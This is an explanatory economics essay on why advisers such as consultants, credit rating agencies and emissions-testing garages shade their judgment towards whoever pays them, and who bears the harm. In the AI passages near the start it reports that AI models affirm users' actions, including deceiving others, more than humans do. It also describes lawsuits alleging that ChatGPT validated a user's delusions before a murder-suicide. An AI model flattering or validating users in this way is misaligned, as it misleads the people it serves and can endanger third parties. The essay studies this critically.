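# Advice that pleases the payer, and whether the payer or others bear the harm

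## Who pays, who relies and who is harmed

Consultants, credit rating agencies, auditors, vehicle inspectors, doctors and others who sell their judgment keep more business when the customer they are judging likes the answer, which gives them a reason to shade it. A flattering report is advice, a rating or a certificate that an adviser has shaded away from their best judgment towards what the payer wants. AI assistants such as ChatGPT raise the same problem, because developers train them partly on their users' approval. Flattering reports do harm in all these trades, but to different people, so the remedies differ too.

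In spring 2022 the American news network CNN launched a subscription streaming service, CNN+. According to Axios' *Big cuts coming for CNN+ after slow start*, CNN executives, with help from the consulting firm McKinsey, expected about 2 million US subscribers in the first year and 15 to 18 million after four years, when the service would break even. They planned to invest around $1 billion over those four years and had already spent about $300 million. Three weeks after the launch, CNN announced that it was closing the service, which had roughly 150,000 subscribers according to a figure repeated by Poynter. CNN's parent company had just merged with Discovery. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2022), Discovery's leadership doubted that CNN+ would turn a profit within a reasonable time and had other plans for streaming. The closure doesn't show that McKinsey told its client what it wanted to hear,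 since an honest forecast can be wrong and three weeks is a short trial. But CNN both bought the forecast and lost the money, so in a case like this the client bears the harm if its adviser endorses a bad plan.

When a garage passes a polluting car, the driver gets the result he wanted and the people along the road breathe the exhaust. New York State licenses private garages to test exhaust emissions, and most of them also sell repairs. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) describe an exchange in which the garage passes the car whatever it emits, and the driver brings it back for service and repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. With older cars, which inspectors test at the tailpipe, a mechanic can make a temporary adjustment or test a cleaner car instead. Studies from California, Mexico and New York that Bennett and colleagues cite estimate that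 between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass, though those estimates are more than a decade old.

### Payer, relying outsider, bystander

The payer chooses the adviser and gives the adviser money or repeat business. A relying outsider did not pay for the adviser's report but acts on it, like an investor who buys a bond because of its rating. A bystander neither paid for the report nor read it, but is harmed by it. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The bystander's loss is clearly an externality. The investor's loss is a less clear case because he chose to buy the bond, though he had no part in the deal that produced the rating.

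| Market | Payer | Relying outsider | Bystander | Who mostly bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Client company | Lenders or partners who see the advice | Staff who lose jobs when the plan fails | Payer |
| Bond ratings | Issuer of the bond | Investors | Savers whose pension fund bought the bond | Relying outsiders |
| Company audits | Audited company | Shareholders and lenders | Employees and suppliers | Relying outsiders |
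| Emissions tests | Driver | The state that accepts the certificate | People who breathe the exhaust | Bystanders |
| AI assistants | User, by subscription or by coming back | Anyone who acts on an answer the user passes on | People whom the user treats differently after the advice | Payer and bystanders, in unsettled proportion |

The entries for bond ratings follow from how rating agencies are paid. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which the issuer pays an agency only if it wants the rating published, and can try another agency if it dislikes the first rating. Sophisticated investors in the model, such as hedge funds, recognize an inflated rating and ask for a better price, while trusting investors believe the rating. The paper's example of a trusting investor is a pension fund manager whose own pay depends only slightly on how the bond performs.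 Company audits work in much the same way, since the company hires the auditor and outsiders use the accounts. Accounting researchers call the search for a lenient auditor "audit shopping".

Emissions testing is unusual because the outsider relying on the certificate is the state itself. The state has garages monitor drivers, and the garages then make side deals with those drivers. When the state believes a false certificate, it loses little, but its residents are harmed.

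AI assistants are the hardest to place in the table. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based access for developers as the company's sources of income, and reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. People on the free tier pay no money, unlike advertisers, but they still belong in the payer's column because an advertising business earns money only if people return, and users' ratings of replies also influence the model's training.

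It is harder to tell whom the flattery harms. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than human respondents did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In such cases, acting on the praise may harm the user, the person they deceived, or both.

Two lawsuits over the same two deaths separate harm to a chatbot's user from harm to someone else. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT, according to the complaints, had validated his delusions about her. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in a California state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug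 on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to a third party is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the allegations are true.

### The informed-payer test

Let g be what the payer gains from the flattering report compared with an honest one, including the pleasure of hearing it. Let h_p be what the payer later loses because the report was false, and h_o what everybody else loses. The informed-payer test is whether the payer would still want the flattering report if they knew it was false and what they would lose because of it.

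- If g < h_p, an informed payer would refuse the report.
- If h_p < g < h_p + h_o, an informed payer still wants it, although it does more harm than good.
- If g > h_p + h_o, an informed payer wants it and it does no net harm. Kind words about a neighbour's watercolours usually belong here.

New York grants a one-year exemption to the owner of a failing car who has already spent more than $450 on repairs, so take $450 as the driver's gain from a lenient pass at the garage. Suppose also (these two figures are invented) that the fault costs the driver $100 in fuel and wear over the year, and that the exhaust costs other people $600 in ill health. The driver comes out $350 ahead and knowingly takes the pass, but he and the others together are $250 worse off. By contrast, a company that gains a few months of confidence from a bad forecast and then loses $300 million on the plan is itself worse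 off, and no buyer who knew both the gain and the loss would pay for that forecast.

Adding up gains and losses in this way can hide a loss to one party. Suppose an inflated rating lets an issuer sell a bond worth $90 for $100. The issuer gains $10 and the investor loses $10, so on these figures alone g equals h_o and the net harm is zero. There is net harm only if something else also goes wrong, such as the money funding a project that honest ratings would have stopped. The investor has a grievance either way. The test therefore sorts cases by who would object to the flattering report, and the overall damage has to be calculated separately.

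### What better information can change

A payer decides based on the loss they expect, e, and flattery works partly by keeping e too low. The payer buys the flattering report as long as g > e. Accurate information about the payer's own losses can raise e as far as h_p, but no further. If g is smaller than h_p, enough information will push e above g, and the payer will go elsewhere. If g is larger, e never passes g and the payer keeps buying. For example, a leaflet that fully informed the driver about engine wear would raise his expected loss from zero to $100, and he would still be $350 ahead.

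The leaflet could instead mention the harm to the neighbours' lungs. That would work on a driver who cares enough about other people. If he counts each dollar of their loss as a fraction a of a dollar of his own, he will refuse the pass when g < h_p + a·h_o. With the figures above, a has to exceed 350/600, or about 58 cents in the dollar. Some drivers may care that much, but the lenient garage can stay in business by serving the rest.

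The prediction, then, is that better information for the payer can stop flattery where the payer bears enough of the loss, but not where others bear it. Even where the payer bears the loss, this isn't guaranteed, because harmed clients often keep paying when they have no way to learn what honest advice would have brought them.

When others bear the loss, the pressure for accurate advice has to come from outside the bargain. Outsiders who rely on the advice can apply some of it themselves. Investors, for example, can lower g by refusing to pay more for bonds with a lenient agency's top rating, which leaves the issuer no reason to buy that rating. Bystanders who breathe exhaust never see the certificate, so they can't discount it and need a court or the state to act for them. A fine or a damages award moves part of h_o onto the payer (in the example, an expected penalty of more than $350 would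 be enough to deter them), and holding the garage liable makes the pass harder to buy. The state can also take the choice of inspector away from the driver. Drivers may well vote for this, since they also breathe other drivers' exhaust.

Competition between advisers should give payers more of what they want, making advice more accurate where informed payers want accuracy and less accurate where they want a pass. Consistent with this, Bennett and colleagues found higher pass rates where more garages competed.

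The prediction would be weakened if payers in some market bore the loss, learned of it in time to act and kept buying flattery. It would also be weakened if outsiders bore the loss and informing the payers was enough to restore honest reports.

### A client who prefers comfort

Some clients know that they would rather feel reassured than be well informed. Although g includes pleasure, most of the comfort they get from flattery doesn't count, because it depends on believing the report and the test assumes a payer who knows it is false. Flattery would pass the test if the remaining comfort were worth more to them than the later loss and nobody else suffered.

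In *Emotional Agency* (2006), Kőszegi models an adviser who knows the true state of affairs and wants only to maximise the client's wellbeing. That wellbeing depends on how things turn out and, with a weight w, on how the client feels beforehand about how they will turn out. When the news is bad, the adviser is tempted to recommend what she would recommend if the news were good. Kőszegi's example is a doctor who recommends fighting an advanced cancer to give the patient some hope, when the patient's physical health does not warrant it. However, the client understands the adviser's motives and discounts her good news.

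In an invented example, a shopkeeper asks an adviser whether to expand. Good and bad markets are equally likely. In a good market, expanding brings her 10. In a bad market, expanding leaves her with nothing, while closing in good order saves 2. With an honest adviser she ends up with 6 on average, and her feelings also average 6, since she expects 10 half the time and 2 the other half. An adviser who always says "expand" leaves her with an average of 5. If she knows his habit, she expects 5 every time, so her average comfort falls too. Feelings based on correct expectations must match the results on average, so shading the advice changes only the number of bad decisions. In Kőszegi's model a larger w makes matters worse, because it gives the adviser more reason to shade.

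Habitual flattery therefore leaves a client who sees through the adviser with less comfort as well as less money, and she would do better to bind the adviser to honesty in advance. When no decision depends on the news, reassurance does no damage in the model, but it brings no extra comfort on average either. A naive client, whom Kőszegi leaves as an extension of the theory, believes the reassurance and does feel better for a while. Whether she is better off overall depends on the size of her later loss, which she is in no position to judge.

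### A manager who spends the owners' money

Under the definition of a payer, one party both chooses the adviser and bears the cost, but in large organisations these are often different people. The executives who planned CNN+, for example, were spending $300 million that was not their own.

Neom, the Saudi project to build cities and resorts in the desert, is an extreme and disputed example. heise online's *Saudi Arabia* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of an internal review. The review reportedly found that managers, with support from McKinsey staff, put unrealistic assumptions into the business plan and hid the real costs from the crown prince. A Neom spokeswoman accused the newspaper of misreading the figures, and McKinsey denied any part in manipulating financial reports. If the review is right, candid advice to the managers would not have helped, because they already knew the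 real costs.

It makes sense to apply the test to whoever chooses the adviser. If that is the manager, then the manager counts as the payer, g is what the manager gains (a bigger project, higher pay, a quiet year), and the owners' loss goes into h_o even though the owners fund the work. The same consulting advice can therefore fall under the case where information fixes the problem or the case where it does not, depending on who chooses the adviser. Giving that choice to someone who answers to the owners should help.

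*Compensation Consultants* (Chacon, Gordon and Yore, 2025) examines executive pay consultants at large US companies from 2007 to 2014, using 6,230 company-years of data. The board, rather than management, hired the consultant at nearly 90% of these companies. Boards were more likely to dismiss a consultant after a large error in the recommended pay, especially when the error favoured the chief executive, and overpaid chief executives earned about $213,700 less after the change of consultant. This discipline lessened where the chief executive was powerful or the board was weak.

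Other evidence is mixed. Chacon and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of consultants hired by management with those hired by boards found no sign that the hope of repeat business raised pay. But a study by Chu, Faasse and Rau found higher pay at some companies after a 2009 US rule made companies disclose what they paid their pay consultants for other services. In its summary of the study, Cambridge Judge Business School (2014) reported that some companies responded by adding pay consultants retained by management, and that chief executives' pay rose 13% at those companies. The published version, *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?*, treats the rule as separating companies likely to have used consultants to extract money from shareholders from those that wanted a properly set salary. If so, the 13% rise may be due as much to the kind of company that added these consultants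 as to the consultants themselves.

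## When flattery harms the client who pays for it

A client who loses money on flattering advice has a good reason to change advisers, but often she can't tell that the advice was flattering. She may also enjoy agreement, or reward it without meaning to. In a large company, the person who picks the adviser may not bear the loss.

### Advice that is hard to judge afterwards

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them (a search good) but has to drink a wine to judge it (an experience good). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving them. A driver whose car runs again knows the fault is gone, but not whether the garage replaced an engine that only needed an adjustment.

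*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes overtreatment (an expensive repair where a cheap one would do), undertreatment (a cheap repair that leaves the fault in place) and overcharging (a bill for work the mechanic never did). It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. Doctors can judge a colleague's recommendation, so the gap suggests that surgeons sell some operations that an informed patient would refuse, although doctors' health may also differ from other people's.

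Flattering advice is a kind of undertreatment, because the client needs to hear that her plan is bad and gets approval instead. Approval is also safer for the adviser, since bad news may lose him the next contract. But strategic advice is harder to judge than a repair. A car that still won't start shows that the mechanic did a bad job, whereas a plan's success or failure doesn't reliably show whether the plan was good.

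Suppose that 60% of the plans an honest adviser approves succeed, against 50% of those a flatterer approves (both figures are invented). A client starts out thinking her adviser is equally likely to be either. If one approved plan fails, she should raise her estimate that he is a flatterer from 50% to only 56%. If he is one, she will need to see the results of about 145 approved plans on average to become 95% sure of it. She would need only about six if plans approved by honest advisers succeeded 90% of the time. Clients can therefore detect flattery from experience when results come often and depend mostly on the advice. A company that launches one streaming service in a decade has too few results to learn from. Honest advisers are also at a disadvantage because a client who drops a bad plan on their advice never sees the loss she avoided.

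### Paying an adviser to agree

A client who cannot check advice against results may check it against her own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that this is a problem inside a firm, because a worker rated on a supervisor's subjective judgment gains by conforming to the supervisor's opinion. An adviser has the same incentive when the client judges advice this way.

A plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and the client's hunch about it is right 70% of the time. An adviser who does the work is right 80% of the time, while one who doesn't can only guess. The client can't see whether he did the work, so she promises him $10,000 if his report matches her own view, which she keeps to herself. An adviser who works and reports honestly will match her when both are right (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), or 62% of the time. A guesser matches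 her half the time. So far, paying for agreement is a sensible way to get effort, because working adds $1,200 to the adviser's expected pay and he will do it if it costs him less than that.

Suppose the adviser picks up a hint of the client's view over lunch. When the hint contradicts his finding, he has to choose which to report. His finding matches her view 62% of the time, so he does better by following the hint if it is more than 62% reliable. He will then follow it whatever he finds, which leaves him no reason to do the work.

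If he knows her view for certain, he collects the $10,000 every time and she in effect acts on her own hunch, which is right 70% of the time. Honest advice would have been right 80% of the time. If she mistakes his agreement for an independent finding, she also becomes too confident, putting the chance that they are right at 0.56/0.62, or about 90%, when it is still 70%.

In Prendergast's model, as in the example, the pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to make people work. A firm may do better by giving up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. In the example, a flat fee would remove the adviser's reason to slant his report, but also his $1,200 incentive to work.

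Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute this trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They show that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. One scheme that would work in the example is for the client to ask the adviser for both his finding and his hint about her view, and to pay him according to how well the two together predict the view she wrote down beforehand. If the hint is 90% reliable and says that she likes the plan, the probability that she does is 94% when his finding is also favourable and 85% when it isn't. An adviser who earns more for a more accurate forecast has no reason to hide an unfavourable finding. But the finding changes the forecast by only nine percentage points, which is a small difference on which to base the reward for weeks of work, and the client would have to know how reliable the hint was.

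A simpler option is for the client to keep her opinion to herself until the report arrives. That is difficult when she has hired the adviser to examine her own plan, because the adviser can tell from the assignment that she favors it.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the real problem lies in government, where there is no market pressure against the habit. Competition probably does remove some of the worst cases, but only where yes-men reduce a firm's profits enough to be noticeable among everything else that affects them. Bankruptcy also comes too late to help the client who took the advice.

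An adviser may slant his recommendation even when nobody pays him to agree. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who ranks the available projects exactly as the client does, but does not care what she would gain by rejecting them all. Suppose a dull reorganisation would do her company the most good, but she would dismiss it as not worth the trouble. The adviser recommends a better-looking acquisition because he prefers that to no project, and both may end up worse off than with the reorganisation.

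### Clients who like to hear that they are right

Some of the demand for agreement comes from the client. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models people who, like Kőszegi's clients, value comfort before the outcome, and who can choose how to interpret and remember news about their prospects. An adviser who supplies the comfortable interpretation is useful to such a client.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors to financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. One portfolio chased returns, meaning the client had bought whatever had recently done well, a mistake that suits an adviser's financial interests. Others ran against those interests, such as a portfolio with stock in a single company or one made up of index funds, which track the market for a very low fee. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes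 and often reinforced those that made the advisers money. They encouraged returns-chasing, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even on clients who arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

Those last clients already held a sensible portfolio, and the advisers tried to talk them out of it rather than flatter them. The advisers seem to have agreed or disagreed with clients depending on which paid more, so a client can't take either as a sign of honesty. Because the auditors were only playing clients, the study can't show how much real clients want confirmation, or whether they would have left an adviser who corrected them.

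Losses from this sort of advice are easy to miss. Suppose two funds both earn 5% a year before fees, but one charges 0.1% a year and the other 1%. After 20 years, $100,000 grows to about $260,000 in the cheap fund and $219,000 in the expensive one. The client in the expensive fund sees her money more than double and may well be grateful to her adviser. By the informed-payer test, she would still want the flattering advice only if hearing it was worth about $41,000 to her.

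### The manager who hires the consultant

According to Source Global Research, a firm that analyses the consulting industry, clients judge consulting at least as much by what they personally gained, such as credit inside the company, as by what the company gained. A manager who spends the owners' money on consultants who endorse her own project can therefore be satisfied even if the project fails, as long as it fails late enough or someone else takes the blame.

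Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, asked 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants whether they agreed that consultants mainly help to carry out tough decisions, by reducing internal resistance and lending legitimacy to what management wants to do anyway. They found that 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed. One consultant wrote that firms use consultants to reach agreed conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders".

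These are opinions from a small survey. A consultant who lends legitimacy to a decision is also not always flattering the client. If a factory really has to close, the consultant's report may spare the company months of argument. The report is flattery if the consultant would have endorsed the closure whatever the figures showed, and then the board learns nothing from it. Nobody knows how often that happens. Bijnens and colleagues point out that there is hardly any evidence even on who inside a firm chooses the consultant.

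### What could correct it

In theory, a market for expert services can keep experts honest without outside regulation. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts have a reason to set prices that make honesty profitable if customers are alike, if using separate experts for diagnosis and treatment would be wasteful, and if the customer can either verify what the expert did or hold him liable for an inadequate job. For example, a garage that earns the same margin on small and large repairs has no reason to recommend the wrong one. An adviser can likewise charge the same fee whether he says yes or no, but he can't as easily make both answers equally good for future business.

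Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tried out several corrections in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Consumers did not know whether they needed a cheap or an expensive service. Sellers found out, then chose which service to provide and which price to charge. A consumer who needed the expensive service and got the cheap one received nothing of value for his money. The experimenters ran 16 versions of the market, switching four conditions on and off:

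- liability, under which the seller had to provide a sufficient service;
- verifiability, under which the seller could charge only for the service he had provided;
- reputation, under which consumers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition, under which consumers could choose among several sellers.

Liability made the market much more efficient, while verifiability had little or no effect, although the theory had predicted that either would be enough. Reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers still often provided too little.

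That result is mainly evidence about repeat dealing, because each consumer in the reputation condition knew only his own history with a seller. Repeat dealing works if the adviser expects enough future business to give up today's gain, and if the client returns because of results and not because the last report was pleasant. Strategy consulting often doesn't meet the first condition. In the Belgian data that Bijnens and colleagues analysed, more than 70% of engagements ended within a year, and a year after a major engagement fewer than 40% of the clients were still buying from any of the large consultancies. Clients who do come back may be rewarding a pleasant report rather than good results, like the New York drivers who took their repair work to the garage that had passed their cars.

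Clients could pool their experience through an adviser's public reputation, which would supply the 145 plans that no single client has. They would have to publish what the adviser told them and how it turned out, but consultancies don't disclose their client lists, and client firms rarely announce that they have hired a consultancy. Reputation did improve quality in an experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, but those buyers could see the quality of what they had bought. It made no difference whether they knew only their own history with a seller or every seller's whole record. Publicity seems to add little when buyers can judge quality themselves, and when they can't, a good reputation may only mean that past clients were pleased.

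Second opinions help only if they are independent. Suppose the client in the yes-man example consults two advisers, both of whom know her view and repeat it. If she believes they reached it separately, she will be 97% sure of something that has a 70% chance of being true, so the second opinion has made her position worse. The second adviser should know neither her view nor the first adviser's verdict, and should have nothing to gain from the plan. This requires a second investigation, which may be too expensive for a small decision. Medicine has a related safeguard in separating doctors from pharmacies, so that whoever prescribes a drug doesn't profit from selling it. Consulting has been moving the other way, as clients increasingly want help carrying out a strategy, so the firm that approves a plan may go on to earn fees from implementing it.

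Professional duties, such as the Hippocratic oath and corresponding legal duties, forbid experts from giving a client less than she needs. These duties work where the profession agrees on what a competent member would have done and where someone other than the client checks, because the client can't tell whether she got what she needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention that in many repair trades the chamber of commerce issues standard working times for common jobs, which a customer can compare with her bill, but no one can issue a similar standard for advice on whether to enter the streaming market.

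Lawsuits may protect clients less than the laboratory results suggest. Liability was the condition that mattered most, but the experimenters imposed it as a rule that sellers could not break. A real client usually has to persuade a court that the advice was worse than a competent adviser would have given, and that it caused her loss. A failed plan proves neither. An email in which the adviser called his own forecast absurd would help, but it is in his files and she may not know it exists. The manager who championed the plan is also badly placed to complain about the advice that supported it, so a lawsuit may have to wait for new management.

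### Do clients gain from consultants on average?

The evidence suggests that firms that hire consultants do modestly better than similar firms that don't, which we wouldn't expect if consultants sold only flattery. Bijnens and colleagues used Belgian tax records of sales between firms from 2002 to 2023 to identify the clients of the ten largest strategy consultancies. They looked for firms whose spending on these consultancies had jumped to at least €50,000 and at least three times the average of the previous three years. They compared 296 such firms with a mix of firms that had never hired any of the ten, weighted so that its earlier trends matched those of the clients.

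Over the five years from the start of the engagement, value added per worker at the clients averaged 3.6% more than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from about zero to 7%. Average wages were 2.7% higher. Productivity gains were larger at firms that had been less productive to begin with, as one would expect if consultants pass on useful methods. The study found no sign that consultants shift money from workers to managers and shareholders, which half of the academics in the survey believed they usually do. Randomised trials elsewhere found larger effects, with productivity rising by 17% in Indian factories and productivity-related measures rising by about 27% at firms in Mexico.

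These results are evidence against the view that clients mostly pay consultants for approval, but they are weaker evidence about how common flattery is. The Belgian firms chose to hire consultants, and some may have been about to improve anyway. The trials in India and Mexico avoid this problem by assigning consulting at random, but this also means they don't test what happens when a manager seeks an adviser to approve a plan she already favours.

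It is also uncertain whether the owners, who pay the fees, benefited overall. The Belgian study found no clear change in profitability, and the researchers declined to calculate a return on the money clients spent. The main comparison includes only firms that were still filing accounts four years after the engagement began, so it leaves out any client that a bad plan had put out of business by then. A rougher check suggested that clients were more likely than other firms to survive, but firms that expect to survive may also be more willing to hire consultants.

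The average client can also gain even when a large minority lose. If 80% of clients gained 6% and the other 20% lost 6%, the average gain would be 3.6%. Even a client who gained may have been flattered, since the same consultants can improve a company's purchasing and endorse its chief executive's favourite acquisition. To measure the harm from flattery, researchers would have to compare flattered clients with others who received franker advice, but tax records, which show what a client paid its consultants, don't include the advice it received.

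## When investors rely on ratings and audits that companies pay for

Like a driver who buys a lenient emissions test, an issuer (the company or bank that sells a bond) usually knows when the rating it buys is generous. But the driver's certificate works even if nobody believes it, while a high rating is normally worth buying only if it leads investors to pay more for the bond.

### How an issuer buys a rating

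A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default, meaning to miss its payments, and of how much investors would then recover. Grades run from AAA down to D, and a grade of BBB− or better counts as investment grade. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The agency sets its prices. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points of a bond's value for most deals, with a minimum of $67,500, according to Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the top rate on a $500 million bond came to $212,500.
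2. The issuer hands over its accounts and often some confidential information, and the agency's analysts form a private view of the risk.
3. The agency tells the issuer what grade it proposes. If the issuer dislikes the grade, it can try another agency.
4. If the issuer accepts, it pays the fee and the agency publishes the grade, which anyone can read for free.
5. Investors decide what to pay for the bond. A better grade usually means that the issuer can offer less interest. Ten basis points less on $500 million would save it $500,000 a year, more than twice the fee.

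Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when rating agencies began charging the companies they rated. Cheap photocopying was spreading at the time, and subscribers could easily pass a rating on to people who hadn't paid.

Going back to investor-paid ratings would not remove every conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants gave a company higher ratings when an important client had invested in it, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were more sophisticated. People who already own a bond also dislike a downgrade, because it cuts the bond's value. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* repeats a remark that ratings quality has surprisingly few supporters.

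### When it pays to inflate a rating

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency loses its future business if it gives a top rating to a bond that it privately judged to be bad and the bond then defaults. If the bond pays in full, nobody finds out. Let q be the probability that the agency's private judgment is right, p the probability that a bad bond defaults, and R the profit from future business. An agency that thinks a bond is bad expects to lose q × p × R by giving it a top rating, so it will do so if the fee is larger.

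The fee depends on how many investors the rating will convince. Sophisticated investors, who know what the agency earns and what it could lose, ignore its ratings if they can see that it passes everything. Let t be the share of trusting investors, who believe every rating. An investor who believes a top rating will pay V_G per unit of the bond and buy two units, while one with no rating to go on will pay V_0 and buy only one. Without a rating, the issuer can collect V_0 from everybody. With an inflated rating it can collect 2 × V_G, but only from the trusting investors. The most it will pay for the inflated rating, per investor in the market, is the difference between the two. If R is also measured per investor, inflating pays when

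2t × V_G − V_0 > q × p × R.

In an invented example, half of all bonds are good and never default, and the other half are bad and default half the time. Each bond pays $100, or nothing if it defaults. The agency judges bonds correctly 90% of the time. A bond is worth $75 if nobody knows anything about it, $95 if an honest agency thinks it is good, and $55 if the agency thinks it is bad. Half of the 100 investors are trusting.

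With no rating, the issuer sells 100 units at $75 and collects $7,500 (the model leaves out the issuer's costs). If it buys a top rating from an agency that passes everything, it can raise the price to $95. The sophisticated investors refuse to buy, but the 50 trusting ones buy two units each, which brings in $9,500. The rating is therefore worth $2,000 to the issuer. An agency that gives a good rating to a bond it thinks is bad has a 45% chance of being caught, so it will inflate the rating if it has less than about $4,400 of future profit to lose. The trusting investors pay $9,500 for bonds worth $7,500 on average, and the agency can collect their entire $2,000 loss as its fee.

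These sums depend heavily on how many investors are trusting. If fewer than about 39% were trusting, the issuer would collect less with the inflated rating than without one, so it wouldn't buy the rating at any price. If 60% were trusting, the rating would be worth $3,900.

An issuer with a good bond does best when every investor believes the rating agency. Suppose the agency has $6,000 of future profit at stake. It would lose $2,700 on average by rating a bad bond highly, which is more than the $2,000 it could charge, so it reports honestly. Sophisticated investors can work this out, so all 100 investors buy two units of a top-rated bond and the issuer collects $19,000, twice as much as with the inflated rating. But the agency must keep its fee below $2,700. Above that, it would gain by rating bad bonds highly, and sophisticated investors would stop believing it.

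Bolton and colleagues expect ratings to be inflated more during booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rare. The evidence they collect from before the 2008 financial crisis fits this. Griffin and Tang studied collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of other debts) issued between 1997 and 2007, and found that 98.6% of the slices rated AAA did not meet the agencies' own reported standard for that grade. Adelino found that yields helped to predict which mortgage securities would do badly later, but only among those rated below AAA. That is what one would expect if buyers of AAA securities knew only their rating.

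### What a second agency changes

Competition reduces what an agency can charge. In the example, a second top rating raises the bond's value to a trusting investor only from $95 to about $99.40. Each of two competing agencies can charge for no more than that increase, or about $440, whereas a single agency could charge $2,000 for an inflated rating. A smaller fee gives an agency less reason to inflate, but the agency also has less future profit to lose if investors catch it. In a two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, and two agencies inflate under the same conditions as one.

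Competition can do harm even when both agencies are honest, because the issuer can shop for ratings and publish only the ones it likes. In the example, the agencies disagree 18% of the time. Trusting investors then see one top rating and think the bond is worth $95. It is worth only $75, because when two equally accurate agencies disagree, the bond is as likely to be bad as good. A bad bond's chance of getting at least one top rating rises from 10% with one agency to 19% with two and 27% with three.

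Bolton and colleagues prove that one honest rating agency produces larger total gains for issuers, agencies and investors than two honest competing agencies do. The result depends on having enough trusting investors, since sophisticated ones would notice the missing rating. Two honest agencies still do better than a monopoly that inflates its ratings, and two agencies would do better than either if every issuer had to buy both ratings.

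How freely an issuer can shop for a favorable rating depends on what it is selling. Moody's and S&P rate practically every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so a company can't suppress a bad grade from either. An issuer of mortgage securities can prevent a rating by withholding information the agency would need. It can also redesign the security, adjusting how the pool of mortgages is split into slices until the top slice only just earns the grade it wants. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, admitted in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

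In the same year, the three largest agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers of such securities would pay for the initial analysis in advance. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, because it earns the same whatever it finds. The issuer could still hide a rating it disliked, so Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to publish every rating that an issuer requests. But an advance fee, like the flat fee in the yes-man example, gives the agency less reason to work carefully. They therefore think a regulator might have to set minimum standards for the agencies' methods.

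### Did charging issuers raise ratings?

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that the two agencies gave to the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

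The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a whole category. It appeared only among bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better grade. The higher ratings cut issuers' interest rates by roughly 10 basis points. Jiang and colleagues put the saving at $51,000 a year per bond in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

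S&P did become more generous, but its old ratings may have been too harsh. An agency that works for the issuer may also learn more about it. Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the switches by both agencies and reports that ratings became more informative. When agencies paid by issuers were more optimistic about a company, it tended to earn higher profits later. Their default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Bonsall concludes that the rise found by Jiang and colleagues came from better information.

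Both findings could be right. Companies volunteer good news more readily than bad news, so a closer relationship might make ratings both higher and more accurate. It is harder to see why better information would raise ratings only where fees were high or credit quality was low, though perhaps weak companies have the most to explain. The switch is good evidence that who pays affects the rating, but it doesn't show that investors lost money as a result.

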